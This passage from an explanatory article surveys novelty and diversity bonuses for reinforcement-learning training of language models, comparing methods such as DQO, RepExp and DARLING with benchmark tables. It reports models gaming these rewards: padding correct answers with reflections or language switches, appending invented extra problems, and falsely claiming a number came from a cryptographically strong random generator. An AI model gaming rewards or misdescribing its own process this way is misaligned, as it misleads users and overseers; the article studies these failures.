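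The method helped most on Countdown-4, a puzzle that asks for an equation combining four numbers to reach a target. Over five runs, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 38.7% with GRPO and 47.4% with the bonus, each with a spread of about 5 points. The bonus lengthened training from 11.7 to 13.0 hours. On an easier version with three or four numbers, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 71.3%. Gao and colleagues used this version to test the method's parts, adding them one at a time. The basic RND reward raised accuracy by 2.3 points, about the same as the spread between runs. The later parts added 1.3 and 0.7 points, so it is hard to say how much they matter.

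In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the model has to make 92 from the numbers 51, 86, 73 and 11 (one way is (86 − 73) × 11 − 51). The model trained with plain GRPO kept adding and subtracting, and repeated combinations it had already tried. The model trained with the bonus also tried multiplication and found an answer. Novelty was useful here, perhaps because a Countdown response is mostly a list of attempted equations, so a different text usually means a different attempt. A proof leaves much more room for rewording. Gao and colleagues' general evidence for wider exploration is weaker than this example. RND error fell more slowly with the bonus, but the bonus rewards RND error, so the slower fall doesn't establish that the model tried more strategies.

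### Unused word sequences

Word overlap offers the clearest test of lexical novelty, because Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used it as a rival to their own method, DARLING, which rewards differences in meaning as judged by a classifier. The rival bonus counts 4-grams, or sequences of four consecutive tokens:

novelty = distinct 4-grams found only in this response / all 4-grams in this response

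Li and colleagues compared each response with the other responses to the same prompt. They multiplied the resulting novelty score by the quality reward, which in mathematics is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers received no reward, however original their wording.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on four sets of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Problems | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, 4-gram bonus | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, 4-gram bonus |
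|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 19.5% | 17.4% | 53.3% | 57.5% |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 7.1% | 7.0% | 26.7% | 32.4% |
| Brumo 2025 | 30 | 24.7% | 25.6% | 63.2% | 60.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 42.3% | 40.0% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Average | | 23.4% | 22.5% | 53.4% | 54.5% |

On average, the bonus lowered accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) by about a point and raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) by a point. The average counts each benchmark equally, and the gain in pass@128 comes from two benchmarks of 30 problems each, with between one and two more problems solved on each. On OlympiadBench, which has more than seven times as many problems as the other three benchmarks together, both measures fell.

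Li and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or reflecting on how difficult the problem was. In the example they print, the model gives its final answer, 8, and keeps writing. It adds a section on the tough parts, which expresses regret about how it assigned the coordinates, and one on what it has learned, which expresses pleasure that the Pythagorean theorem works in more than two dimensions. It then turns to similar problems, suggests extending them to four dimensions, and finishes by rating the problem's difficulty for the AMC 8, a school mathematics competition.

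A model can raise its reward by adding unusual text that doesn't help solve the problem. Suppose a solution has 200 4-grams, 60 of which appear in no other response, for a novelty of 0.30. If the model adds 100 more 4-grams of personal reflection and 95 of them are unique, novelty rises to 155/300, or 0.52. The answer is still correct, so the reward rises by the same proportion. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage, so it reinforces the reflection along with the mathematics. Switching languages raises novelty even more, since a solution in French shares hardly any 4-grams with fifteen in English. The correctness requirement keeps wrong answers from being rewarded, but the verifier doesn't evaluate the text around a correct answer.

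The 4-gram bonus did better in open-ended writing. After training with it on general chat prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of 3.59 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which counts differences in meaning. Training with the classifier-based bonus gave 5.49, about the same as the original model's 5.28. Li and colleagues compare these figures with 2.08 for standard GRPO, but both bonus methods also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO without that division gave 2.28. Removing the division also accounts for most of the apparent improvement in quality. The AlpacaEval win rate was 48.7% for standard GRPO, 52.6% without the division, and 53.8% with the 4-gram bonus added. The bonus therefore increased variety of meaning without lowering judged quality, but it recovered slightly less than half of the variety that GRPO had removed.

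A bonus for unlikely responses had a similar effect. On the same model, Li and colleagues tested the method from *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which gives less probable responses a higher reward. It averaged 3.53 distinct answers. It had a lower AlpacaEval win rate than standard GRPO (45.6%) but a higher score for creative writing. New wording sometimes brings new content, especially where many answers are acceptable.

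More varied wording can also come with less varied meaning. Sun and colleagues tested a reward that combines word overlap, embedding similarity and entropy, originally designed to find prompts that make models misbehave. On TL;DR, all four models produced more distinct word sequences than with ordinary RLHF. But in three of the four, the summaries became more alike by embedding similarity, which the reward was also meant to discourage.

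### Rewarding confidence instead

If improbable wording is such a poor guide, a designer might consider rewarding its opposite. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with no verifier and no correct answers, using only a measure of confidence. Their method, INTUITOR, replaces the task reward in GRPO with self-certainty, which is the average distance of the model's next-token distribution from one in which all tokens are equally likely:

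self-certainty = −(1 / (T × |V|)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(|V| × p(j | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁))

V is the vocabulary, |V| is its size and j indexes its tokens. With a two-token vocabulary, self-certainty is 0 when both tokens have a probability of 0.5, 0.51 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B after training on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The last two benchmarks test programming, which was not part of the training.

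| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO with correct answers | INTUITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

A reward that favours what the model already finds probable thus achieved most of GRPO's improvement in mathematics and a larger improvement than GRPO in programming. Some of this improvement came from making the output more coherent. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote repetitive text before training and scored 0% on LiveCodeBench. INTUITOR taught it to write coherent reasoning and structured code, which raised its score to 9.9%. But the result also suggests that a model can become much more accurate on a single attempt by relying more consistently on what it can already do. A rise in pass@1 is therefore weak evidence that a novelty bonus has led a model to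 anything new.

These tests don't measure what happened to the models' range, because Zhao and colleagues generated one response per problem, always taking the most probable token. There is reason to expect some loss of range, because a confidence reward gives an unfamiliar method no credit for being right and can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. The reward relies on confidence tracking correctness, a link that Dai and colleagues saw disappear during ordinary GRPO training.

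Yang and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's confidence may be a more natural signal than novelty for deciding whether it needs to explore. Their method, DACE, rewards confidence on easy problems and penalises it on hard ones, so the model has a reason to try something unusual only where its usual answers fail.

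## What does a model learn when distance between embeddings counts as new?

A surprisal bonus rewards a synonym as readily as a new idea. Embeddings are meant to fix this by placing similar texts close together. Replacing "big" with "large" should barely move a response's embedding, while changing the response's subject should move it a long way. A designer can then reward the language model for producing responses whose embeddings are spread out. What the model learns depends on what the embedding records and how the designer measures the spread.

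### How a response becomes a vector

Many designers use an outside sentence encoder, a small network that turns a complete response into an embedding, a single list of numbers called a vector. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses one called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in its method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). DQO scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

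The vector can also come from the language model itself. At each token, a model computes a hidden state, a vector of internal activations from which it predicts the next token. RepExp, the method in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2026), averages these states over the whole response. In a test on puzzles about combining four numbers to make 24, RepExp was more than twice as efficient with this average as with the state at the end of the response.

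Every embedding leaves out some information. *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool with 22 measures of spread, can measure variety in meaning, style, language or speaker, depending on which embedding model the user picks. The choice seems to matter less among general-purpose encoders. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tried several of these encoders and got similar results, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports close agreement between two encoders on open-ended text.

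A proof and a copy of it with one sign reversed have the same topic and vocabulary and nearly all the same sentences, so a sentence encoder will probably place them close together, even though only one is valid. Hidden states help predict the next token, so they also carry information about formatting and tone. Averaging them dilutes any step that takes up only a few tokens, and two solutions often differ in such a step.

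### Pairwise distance, determinants and elliptical bonuses

Suppose a model gives four responses to a prompt, and responses with different letters have vectors at right angles. The table compares three scores for the whole set.

| Responses | Average pairwise distance | Determinant | Log determinant after adding the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.67 | 0 | 2.20 |
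| A, A, B, C | 0.83 | 0 | 2.48 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 2.77 |

Average pairwise distance is the mean of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. Two copies of response A and two of response B still score 0.67 when A and B have a cosine similarity of 0, because four of the six pairs contain one A and one B. If A and B point in opposite directions, the score rises to 1.33, which is the maximum for four responses and the same score that four evenly spread responses would get. A model can therefore reach the maximum by alternating between two answers whose embeddings point in opposite directions.

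Several methods reward diversity using the similarity between pairs of responses. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each response's reward by 1 plus the sum of its similarities to the others in its group. If three responses are identical and a fourth has no similarity to them, the fourth keeps its full reward and the other three each keep a third. The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7%. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes how much the group's overall diversity would change without each response, and adds the result to that response's advantage. Average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%. Both gains are in single-attempt accuracy, so they don't show that the models found more ways to solve a problem.

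A simple defence against duplicates is to measure each response's distance to the nearest other response, as *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does. If the responses are A, A, B and B, each scores 0 because it has an identical copy.

DQO scores a group of responses by the determinant of the similarity matrix L, whose entries are the cosine similarities between the responses. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. For two responses with similarity s, it equals 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated responses, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9, and 0 for duplicates. In a larger group, one exact duplicate flattens the shape and makes the whole group's score 0, however varied the rest are.

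DQO rewards the logarithm of the determinant, which is minus infinity when the determinant is 0, so for training Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues add the identity matrix I and use log det(L + I). Two pairs of duplicates then earn about four-fifths of the maximum (last column of the table). Adding only a tenth of the identity matrix penalizes duplicates far more heavily. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, this raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 69% to 96%, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

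RepExp uses an elliptical bonus, which compares a new vector h with the vectors hⱼ of other responses:

b = hᵀ (ρI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹ h

Here ρ is a regularization constant. With ρ = 1, a vector of length 1 in a direction the model has already used n times gets a bonus of 1/(1 + n), provided the other vectors are at right angles to it. The bonus is 1 for a new direction, 1/2 for one used once, and 1/10 for one used nine times. A response halfway between a new direction and one used nine times gets the average of their bonuses, 0.55.

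The formula comes from linear regression, where it bounds the error of a predictor fitted to the earlier vectors when it is applied to a new one, so it behaves more like information gain than like surprisal. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 independent directions, so the bonus would eventually shrink toward zero even for random text if the record of earlier responses kept growing. But Tuyls and colleagues reset the record for each group of rollouts during training, so the model can earn the same bonus again at the next step.

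The determinant and the elliptical bonus are closely related. DQO credits each response with the amount it adds to log det(L + I). This amount equals log(1 + b), where b is the response's elliptical bonus against the rest of the group with ρ = 1. DQO and RepExp differ more in where they get their vectors and how they combine the bonus with the task reward.

### Tokyo, 97 times out of 100

In their simplest experiment, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and give a reason. They sampled 100 recommendations from each version of the model. The last column below gives the chance that two recommendations picked from the 100 name different cities.

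| Training | Recommendations | Chance of different cities |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 6% |
| Pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 63% |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 71% |

The model trained on pairwise distance mostly recommended two cities, as expected from the arithmetic. The model trained on the determinant recommended eleven, but seven of them appeared only once and three accounted for 86 of the 100 recommendations. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from rewarding embedding distance at all, and using the determinant added less.

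On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2% and left pass@1 almost unchanged. An entropy bonus, which is a simpler method, did slightly better at 92.6%, though DQO reached 93.3% with five times the weight on diversity. On Dolly, the entropy bonus lowered the average quality score from 5.65 to 4.71, while DQO raised it to 5.92, so only DQO worked on both tasks.

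Most of the diversity scores in these experiments count overlapping words, so they are a poor measure of variety in meaning. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini and human participants which model gave more varied answers. On 18 prompts, the human scores never favoured the baseline and averaged 0.66 for DQO, where 0.5 means no preference. The paper describes the human and GPT-4o-mini scores as highly correlated, but the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.4.

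### An extra problem after the answer

DQO's results on GSM8K depend on a reward model that scores the whole response. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues rewarded only a correct final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add unrelated material. In one example, it correctly solves a word problem about gold and silver coins, then poses and starts to solve a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

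One vector has to represent the entire text, so adding unrelated material can increase the distance between two responses. Suppose two responses contain the same solution, and each then adds a different problem as long as that solution. If the encoder averaged the two halves, and the embeddings of the solution and the two extra problems were at right angles to one another, the responses' similarity would fall from 1 to 0.5. The determinant of their similarity matrix would rise from 0 to 0.75, although neither response contains a new way of solving the original problem.

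The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt, so that an irrelevant addition would reduce the bonus. The model switched to additions that looked relevant. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks in five days, it correctly answered 5, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

A reward model removed the effect because it scored the extra text along with the answer. With the 4-gram bonus, the model also padded its responses when a verifier checked only the answer, adding reflections on how hard the problem was. Replacing word overlap with embeddings changed which kind of padding was rewarded, but the model still had an incentive to pad. Using a reward model also gives up some of the appeal of automatic checking, since designers often choose a verifier to avoid relying on a learned judge of quality.

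### Choosing which samples to check

Tuyls and colleagues first tested RepExp without any training. They sampled thousands of responses to each question, usually 6,400, and picked one at random to start with. RepExp then repeatedly chose the response with the highest elliptical bonus relative to those already chosen. The researchers counted how many responses a verifier had to check before it found a correct one, and compared this with the number needed when responses were picked at random.

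For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved this measure by about 50% on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and Game of 24. It helped most on hard questions. On the hardest Game of 24 puzzles, Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks. The method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool.

Needing fewer checks matters most when each check is expensive. Tuyls and colleagues also applied RepExp to protein sequences, which researchers would ordinarily have to test in a laboratory. It cut the average number of checks needed to find a plausible sequence from 240.3 to 6.7. "Plausible" meant only that structure-prediction software gave the sequence high confidence scores, though, and nobody made the proteins.

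RepExp failed in two cases. Weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse than random selection, perhaps because their hidden states represent the responses poorly. RepExp also did worse than random selection when the researchers sampled the pool at a temperature of 1.5. They suspect that high temperatures produce incoherent responses that look novel in the embedding space but are seldom correct, which would be a version of the noisy TV problem.

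### Training with the elliptical bonus

For training, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to GRPO's reward with a weight of 0.01. They took the hidden states from the unchanged base model, so the measure of novelty stayed fixed while the trained model changed. The extra pass through the base model made each step take about 1.37 times as long. They gave no bonus when all eight rollouts were wrong, because giving one hurt performance.

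The RepExp paper trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared RepExp against GRPO and Unlikeliness, the bonus that *Rewarding the Unlikely* gives to improbable correct answers. The table shows roughly how many samples RepExp needed to match each other method's pass@256, calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Benchmark | To match GRPO | To match Unlikeliness |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46 | 62 |
| GSM8K | 19 | 85 |
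| AIME 2024 | 80 | 122 |

These ratios make the gains look larger than the differences in accuracy do. On GSM8K the models solve well over 90% of problems at large k, so the curves are nearly flat and a small gain in pass@k corresponds to needing far fewer samples.

The comparison also depends on k, the number of samples, and RepExp was slightly less accurate when k was small. On MATH and GSM8K it matched or beat Unlikeliness from k = 2 onwards, but on AIME 2024 it was slightly behind until k = 64, so there is little reason to prefer it on AIME with only a handful of samples. The Unlikeliness baseline also left out several of the original method's other changes to GRPO, including a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the two bonuses, but not of the two complete methods.

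The clearest result is at large k, where GRPO fell below the base model and RepExp matched or exceeded it. Tuyls and colleagues conclude that exploration eliminated diversity collapse. They also found that the base model assigned lower probability to RepExp's responses than to GRPO's, and took this as a sign of new behaviour. This evidence is weaker because unusual wording would also lower the probability.

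The bonus lies between 0 and 1, so at a weight of 0.01 it can change a reward by at most 0.01. If four of eight rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5, and the bonus shifts an advantage by no more than about 0.02. If all eight are correct, their rewards differ only because of the bonus, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the weight. The bonus should therefore act mainly on problems that the model already solves reliably, where it favours less typical correct answers. That would help preserve variety, but it gives little direct help with finding a first correct answer.

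### Do embedding distances match human judgments?

Embedding distance agrees best with people's judgments when differences in topic or content matter. *PLDiv* (2026) compared several embedding-based measures with people's ratings of how varied sets of ten responses were in prompt completion and dialogue. Its proposed measure tracked those ratings consistently well. However, the ratings describe whole sets, while training has to reward individual responses.

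An answer's embedding distance from other answers seems to be a poor guide to whether it is correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether responses that lay further apart also differed more in reward. For over 80% of prompts they found no statistically significant relationship, though a test on one prompt's responses can miss a weak one. They argue from this result that correctness rewards overlook diversity.

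Strategy is harder to detect than topic, because all solutions to a problem share its topic. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 17 annotators 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether the two solutions in each pair used the same approach. The annotators considered each solution's mathematical tools, problem setup and viewpoint. Each pair received two labels, which agreed 80% of the time.

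Cosine distance sometimes placed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. Lee and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as restated conditions and routine setup, and this hides the part that differs. Second, rewording a solution increases its distance from others that use the same approach, although embeddings are supposed to discount such changes. When the researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, the distance between solutions with the same approach exceeded the distance between original solutions with different approaches.

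Lee and colleagues then tested whole sets of solutions, using a language-model judge to sort them by approach. Cosine distance could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but was much less reliable at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Other embedding models, including two built for code, showed the same pattern. An embedding bonus might therefore help a model that has collapsed onto a single method find a second, but do little to help it find a third or fourth.

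The researchers also retrained DQO and counted the distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem. The accuracy figures below are for OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems.

| Model | Training | Approaches per 16 correct solutions | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 2.30 | 15.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 1.79 | 27.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DQO | 1.85 | 26.5% | 63.9% |
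| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1.96 | 19.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 1.76 | 37.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DQO | 1.51 | 31.9% | 66.2% |

With the smaller model, DQO kept slightly more approaches than GRPO but was slightly less accurate. With the larger model, DQO kept fewer approaches and was less accurate at both values of k. Lee and colleagues counted approaches only on problems that every version of the smaller model could solve at least 16 times, so the counts don't show whether the bonus helps a model find a first solution to a harder problem.

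## Can a classifier or judge tell a new idea from new wording?

Two rewordings of one solution can be further apart in embedding distance than two different solutions. Some researchers therefore train a small classifier on labelled pairs, or prompt a large language model, to judge whether two responses differ in substance. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as a difference in substance, and the reward depends on that decision.

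### What the reader would gain

In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues count an answer as distinct if it would benefit someone who has already seen the others. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses themselves, trained a classifier on 1,000 and kept 100 for testing. The paper reports the classifier's test accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Standard measures of text similarity, such as BLEU and BERTScore, matched the human labels less well than the classifier did.

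The benchmark sorts responses into groups one at a time. It compares each new response with a random member of each existing group and adds it to the first group where the classifier labels the pair a match. If there is no match, the response starts a new group. The benchmark counts each group as one distinct answer.

Mistakes accumulate in this procedure. If a classifier wrongly separated 21% of equivalent pairs, and its mistakes were independent, it would sort ten equivalent responses into about two groups on average, instead of one. Near-identical texts are easier to classify than those pairs, but the counts are still more useful for comparing models than as literal totals.

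The labels also cover a limited range of tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of the prompts and used GPT-4o to select the other 1,000 from real conversations, keeping English requests with several valid answers and excluding requests for code. A classifier trained on stories and shopping advice has learned little about proofs. The definition also depends on the reader, since a second proof of a theorem may be useless to someone who only needs the result but valuable to a mathematician.

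### How DARLING uses the labels

The NoveltyBench classifier can read only 512 tokens, so for DARLING (ICLR 2026), Li and colleagues used the same labels to train one that reads up to 8,192. The new classifier agreed with people on 78 of 100 test pairs, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini did when prompted to make the same judgement.

During training, the model writes eight responses to each prompt and the classifier sorts them into clusters. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it:

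diversity = number of responses in other clusters / (group size − 1)

reward = quality × diversity

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. Each of the remaining jokes differs from all three others, so its diversity is 1. If all four have a quality of 0.6, each bug joke gets a reward of 0.4 and each of the others gets 0.6. An original joke with a quality of 0.3 would get 0.3, less than either bug joke.

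They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, with a reward model scoring quality.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | AlpacaEval win rate | EQ-Bench creative writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
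| Llama 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

DARLING preserved the smaller model's variety, increased the larger model's, and improved the quality of both. Much of the effect on variety depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, the 8B model trained on the same diversity reward gave only 3.35 distinct answers. Li and colleagues explain that the division magnifies small, noisy differences between reward-model scores.

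NoveltyBench is not an independent test of DARLING, because their classifiers were trained on the same labels and may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the responses on AlpacaEval and EQ-Bench, so this problem is less likely to affect the quality results.

Some of the paper's examples also raise doubts. In one, a user asks for a single suggestion of where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, and justifies each choice. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, even though the user had asked not to hear them.

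In another example, the original model picks 53 every time someone asks for a number between 1 and 100. The trained model picks 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four responses say the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, though the model didn't use one. If the classifier treats a new explanation as a new answer, the model can keep the same number and earn the bonus by inventing an explanation, which is easy to do.

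### Adding or multiplying

Li and colleagues also tried adding the quality and diversity rewards instead of multiplying them, after putting both on the same scale. With addition, the 8B model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2% and gave 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 55.2% and 5.49 with multiplication. Addition scored slightly higher on another set of creative writing prompts (69.2% against 68.8%), but the difference was well within the margin of error. They preferred multiplication partly because it needs no weight to balance the two rewards.

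The comparison used only open-ended prompts, where a reward model gives most responses some credit. Whether to multiply or add the quality and novelty scores probably matters more in mathematics, where multiplying gives a novel wrong answer no reward and adding would still give it some.

### A different classifier for mathematics

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a new classifier on solutions from eight models, with labels from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifier matched those labels on 89% of 200 test pairs, which measures agreement with a model, not with people. On chat responses, general-purpose models had matched human judgements less well than the trained classifier did, which gives some reason to doubt the Llama labels too.

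The resulting reward still raised accuracy substantially. This table shows pass@128 for two Qwen3 models and lists OlympiadBench separately because it is by far the largest of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | OlympiadBench | 71.1% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| 4B | Average of four | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| 14B | OlympiadBench | 73.8% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
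| 14B | Average of four | 55.3% | 60.0% | 70.2% |

The average gains over GRPO are 7.6 and 10.2 points. The gains on OlympiadBench are smaller, at 4.0 and 4.9 points, but that benchmark has far more problems, and GRPO had scored below the untrained models on it. Pass@1 also rose, by 3.5 points for the 4B model. For the 14B model, the paper's summary reports a rise of 1.9 points, but its results for the individual benchmarks imply 3.9.

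The normalization change can't explain these results, because removing the division from plain GRPO made almost no difference in mathematics. The classifier also did much better than the bonus for unused word sequences. A verifier checks the final answers, so the model can't raise pass@128 just by fooling the classifier. But pass@128 doesn't measure how many strategies the model used.

### Rewarding rare strategies

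*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. In one of its examples, two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that apply the quadratic formula follow the same strategy even if one shows more steps, whereas factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different strategy.

Their method, Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, shows the judge all eight rollouts for a problem and asks it to group them by strategy. It then shrinks the advantages of rollouts in large groups:

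new advantage = GRPO advantage / fᵅ

Here f is the number of rollouts in the group that share the strategy, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method favours rare strategies. The following example uses α = 1 and a problem where half the rollouts are correct.

| Rollouts | GRPO advantage | f | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, common strategy | +1 | 6 | +0.17 |
| 3 wrong, common strategy | −1 | 6 | −0.17 |
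| 1 correct, rare strategy | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 wrong, another rare strategy | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The formula gives rare successes a larger reward, as intended, but it also penalises a rare failure six times as heavily as a common one. After a few unlucky attempts, the model could stop trying a promising method that it hasn't yet mastered.

If all eight rollouts are correct, every GRPO advantage is 0, so dividing it changes nothing and the method can't directly preserve a second strategy on problems the model already solves every time. DARLING can, because it applies diversity to the reward before GRPO subtracts the group mean, so rare correct answers still get higher advantages than common ones. Neither method helps when every mathematics rollout is wrong.

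Hu and colleagues report AUC@K, which is roughly the average pass@k for k from 1 to K. The table shows AUC@256 for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

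The method beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, though it only matched the untrained model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Its lead over other exploration methods was often small. On the same exam, for example, Qwen3-8B had an AUC@128 of 0.264 with this method and 0.261 with one that concentrates updates on uncertain tokens.

Hu and colleagues checked for real variety by collecting human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counting how many of the human methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on sixteen. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the untrained model found two. This evidence is unusually direct, but a more accurate model has more correct answers to count, so its coverage can rise even if its mix of strategies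 stays the same. The comparison also leaves out a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

The judge adds a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model. For models with longer responses, the judge could have to read about 164,000 tokens per problem, from eight rollouts of up to 20,480 tokens each. Further prompts convert its written analysis into group labels. DARLING's classifiers are much smaller, and eight responses form only 28 pairs, but someone has to supply labels for each new kind of task.

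### Counting final answers

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count how often the model has given each final answer to a question, without judging the reasoning. A program recognizes mathematically equivalent answers. There are far fewer answers than ways of reaching them. Even with many samples, their untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

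Song and colleagues found that GRPO narrowed the range of answers even on questions the model had never solved. They conclude that the narrowing spreads from questions the model has solved, because unsolved questions produce no reward gradient.

Their simplest bonus favours answers the model has rarely given:

bonus = min(1, 1/√N)

N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to the question. They add the bonus to the advantage but exclude the final answer's tokens from the update. Otherwise the model could learn to write an unusual answer at the end without changing its reasoning.

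This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve its test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewards the model too often for repeating answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. Song and colleagues turn the bonus off when every answer in a group is correct, so that it doesn't penalize correct answers.

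Another version penalizes answers that repeat within the current group. On unsolved training questions, eight rollouts contained an average of 5.39 different answers, compared with 4.81 under GRPO. On solved questions, both methods averaged 2.28. Penalizing repetition worked better here than rewarding unique answers, which brought no meaningful improvement.

Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified choice problem in which K reasoning paths lead to m possible answers, where m is much smaller than K. Knowing which paths share an answer does not help much in the worst case. But if learning about one path also improves how the model handles others with the same answer, the reward lost while exploring over T rounds grows no faster than √(mT log T), which depends on the number of answers rather than the number of paths.

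Changing the wording can't earn this bonus, but the count also ignores differences in method. Factoring and the quadratic formula count as identical because they give the same roots, while an arithmetic slip counts as novel if it produces a new wrong answer. The bonus therefore helps more with finding a correct answer than with keeping several correct methods. It also requires answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used for stories or most proofs.

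*VANE* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines novelty of outcome with novelty of the reasoning process, measured by differences in meaning. In principle, it can detect both a new answer and a new route to an old one. It strengthens the reward for rare, high-quality solutions and penalizes reasoning that is different but wrong, though this penalty may also discourage unfamiliar methods that fail at first. He and colleagues report improvements on eight benchmarks with models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

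### Do judges agree with people?

People disagree about what makes two solutions different. The human labels that Lee and colleagues collected agreed only 80% of the time. Researchers also instruct their judges differently. Hu and colleagues tell theirs to ignore differences in intermediate steps, while Li and colleagues tell theirs to count such differences when they are crucial to the solution. The same two proofs could therefore count as one strategy under one reward and two under the other.

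Language-model judges do fairly well on related tasks. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 82% agreement between these judges and people on which of two responses showed a named reasoning strategy more clearly. Agreement was lowest for procedural planning, at 75%. Recognizing a named strategy is easier than finding out how many strategies a set of solutions contains.

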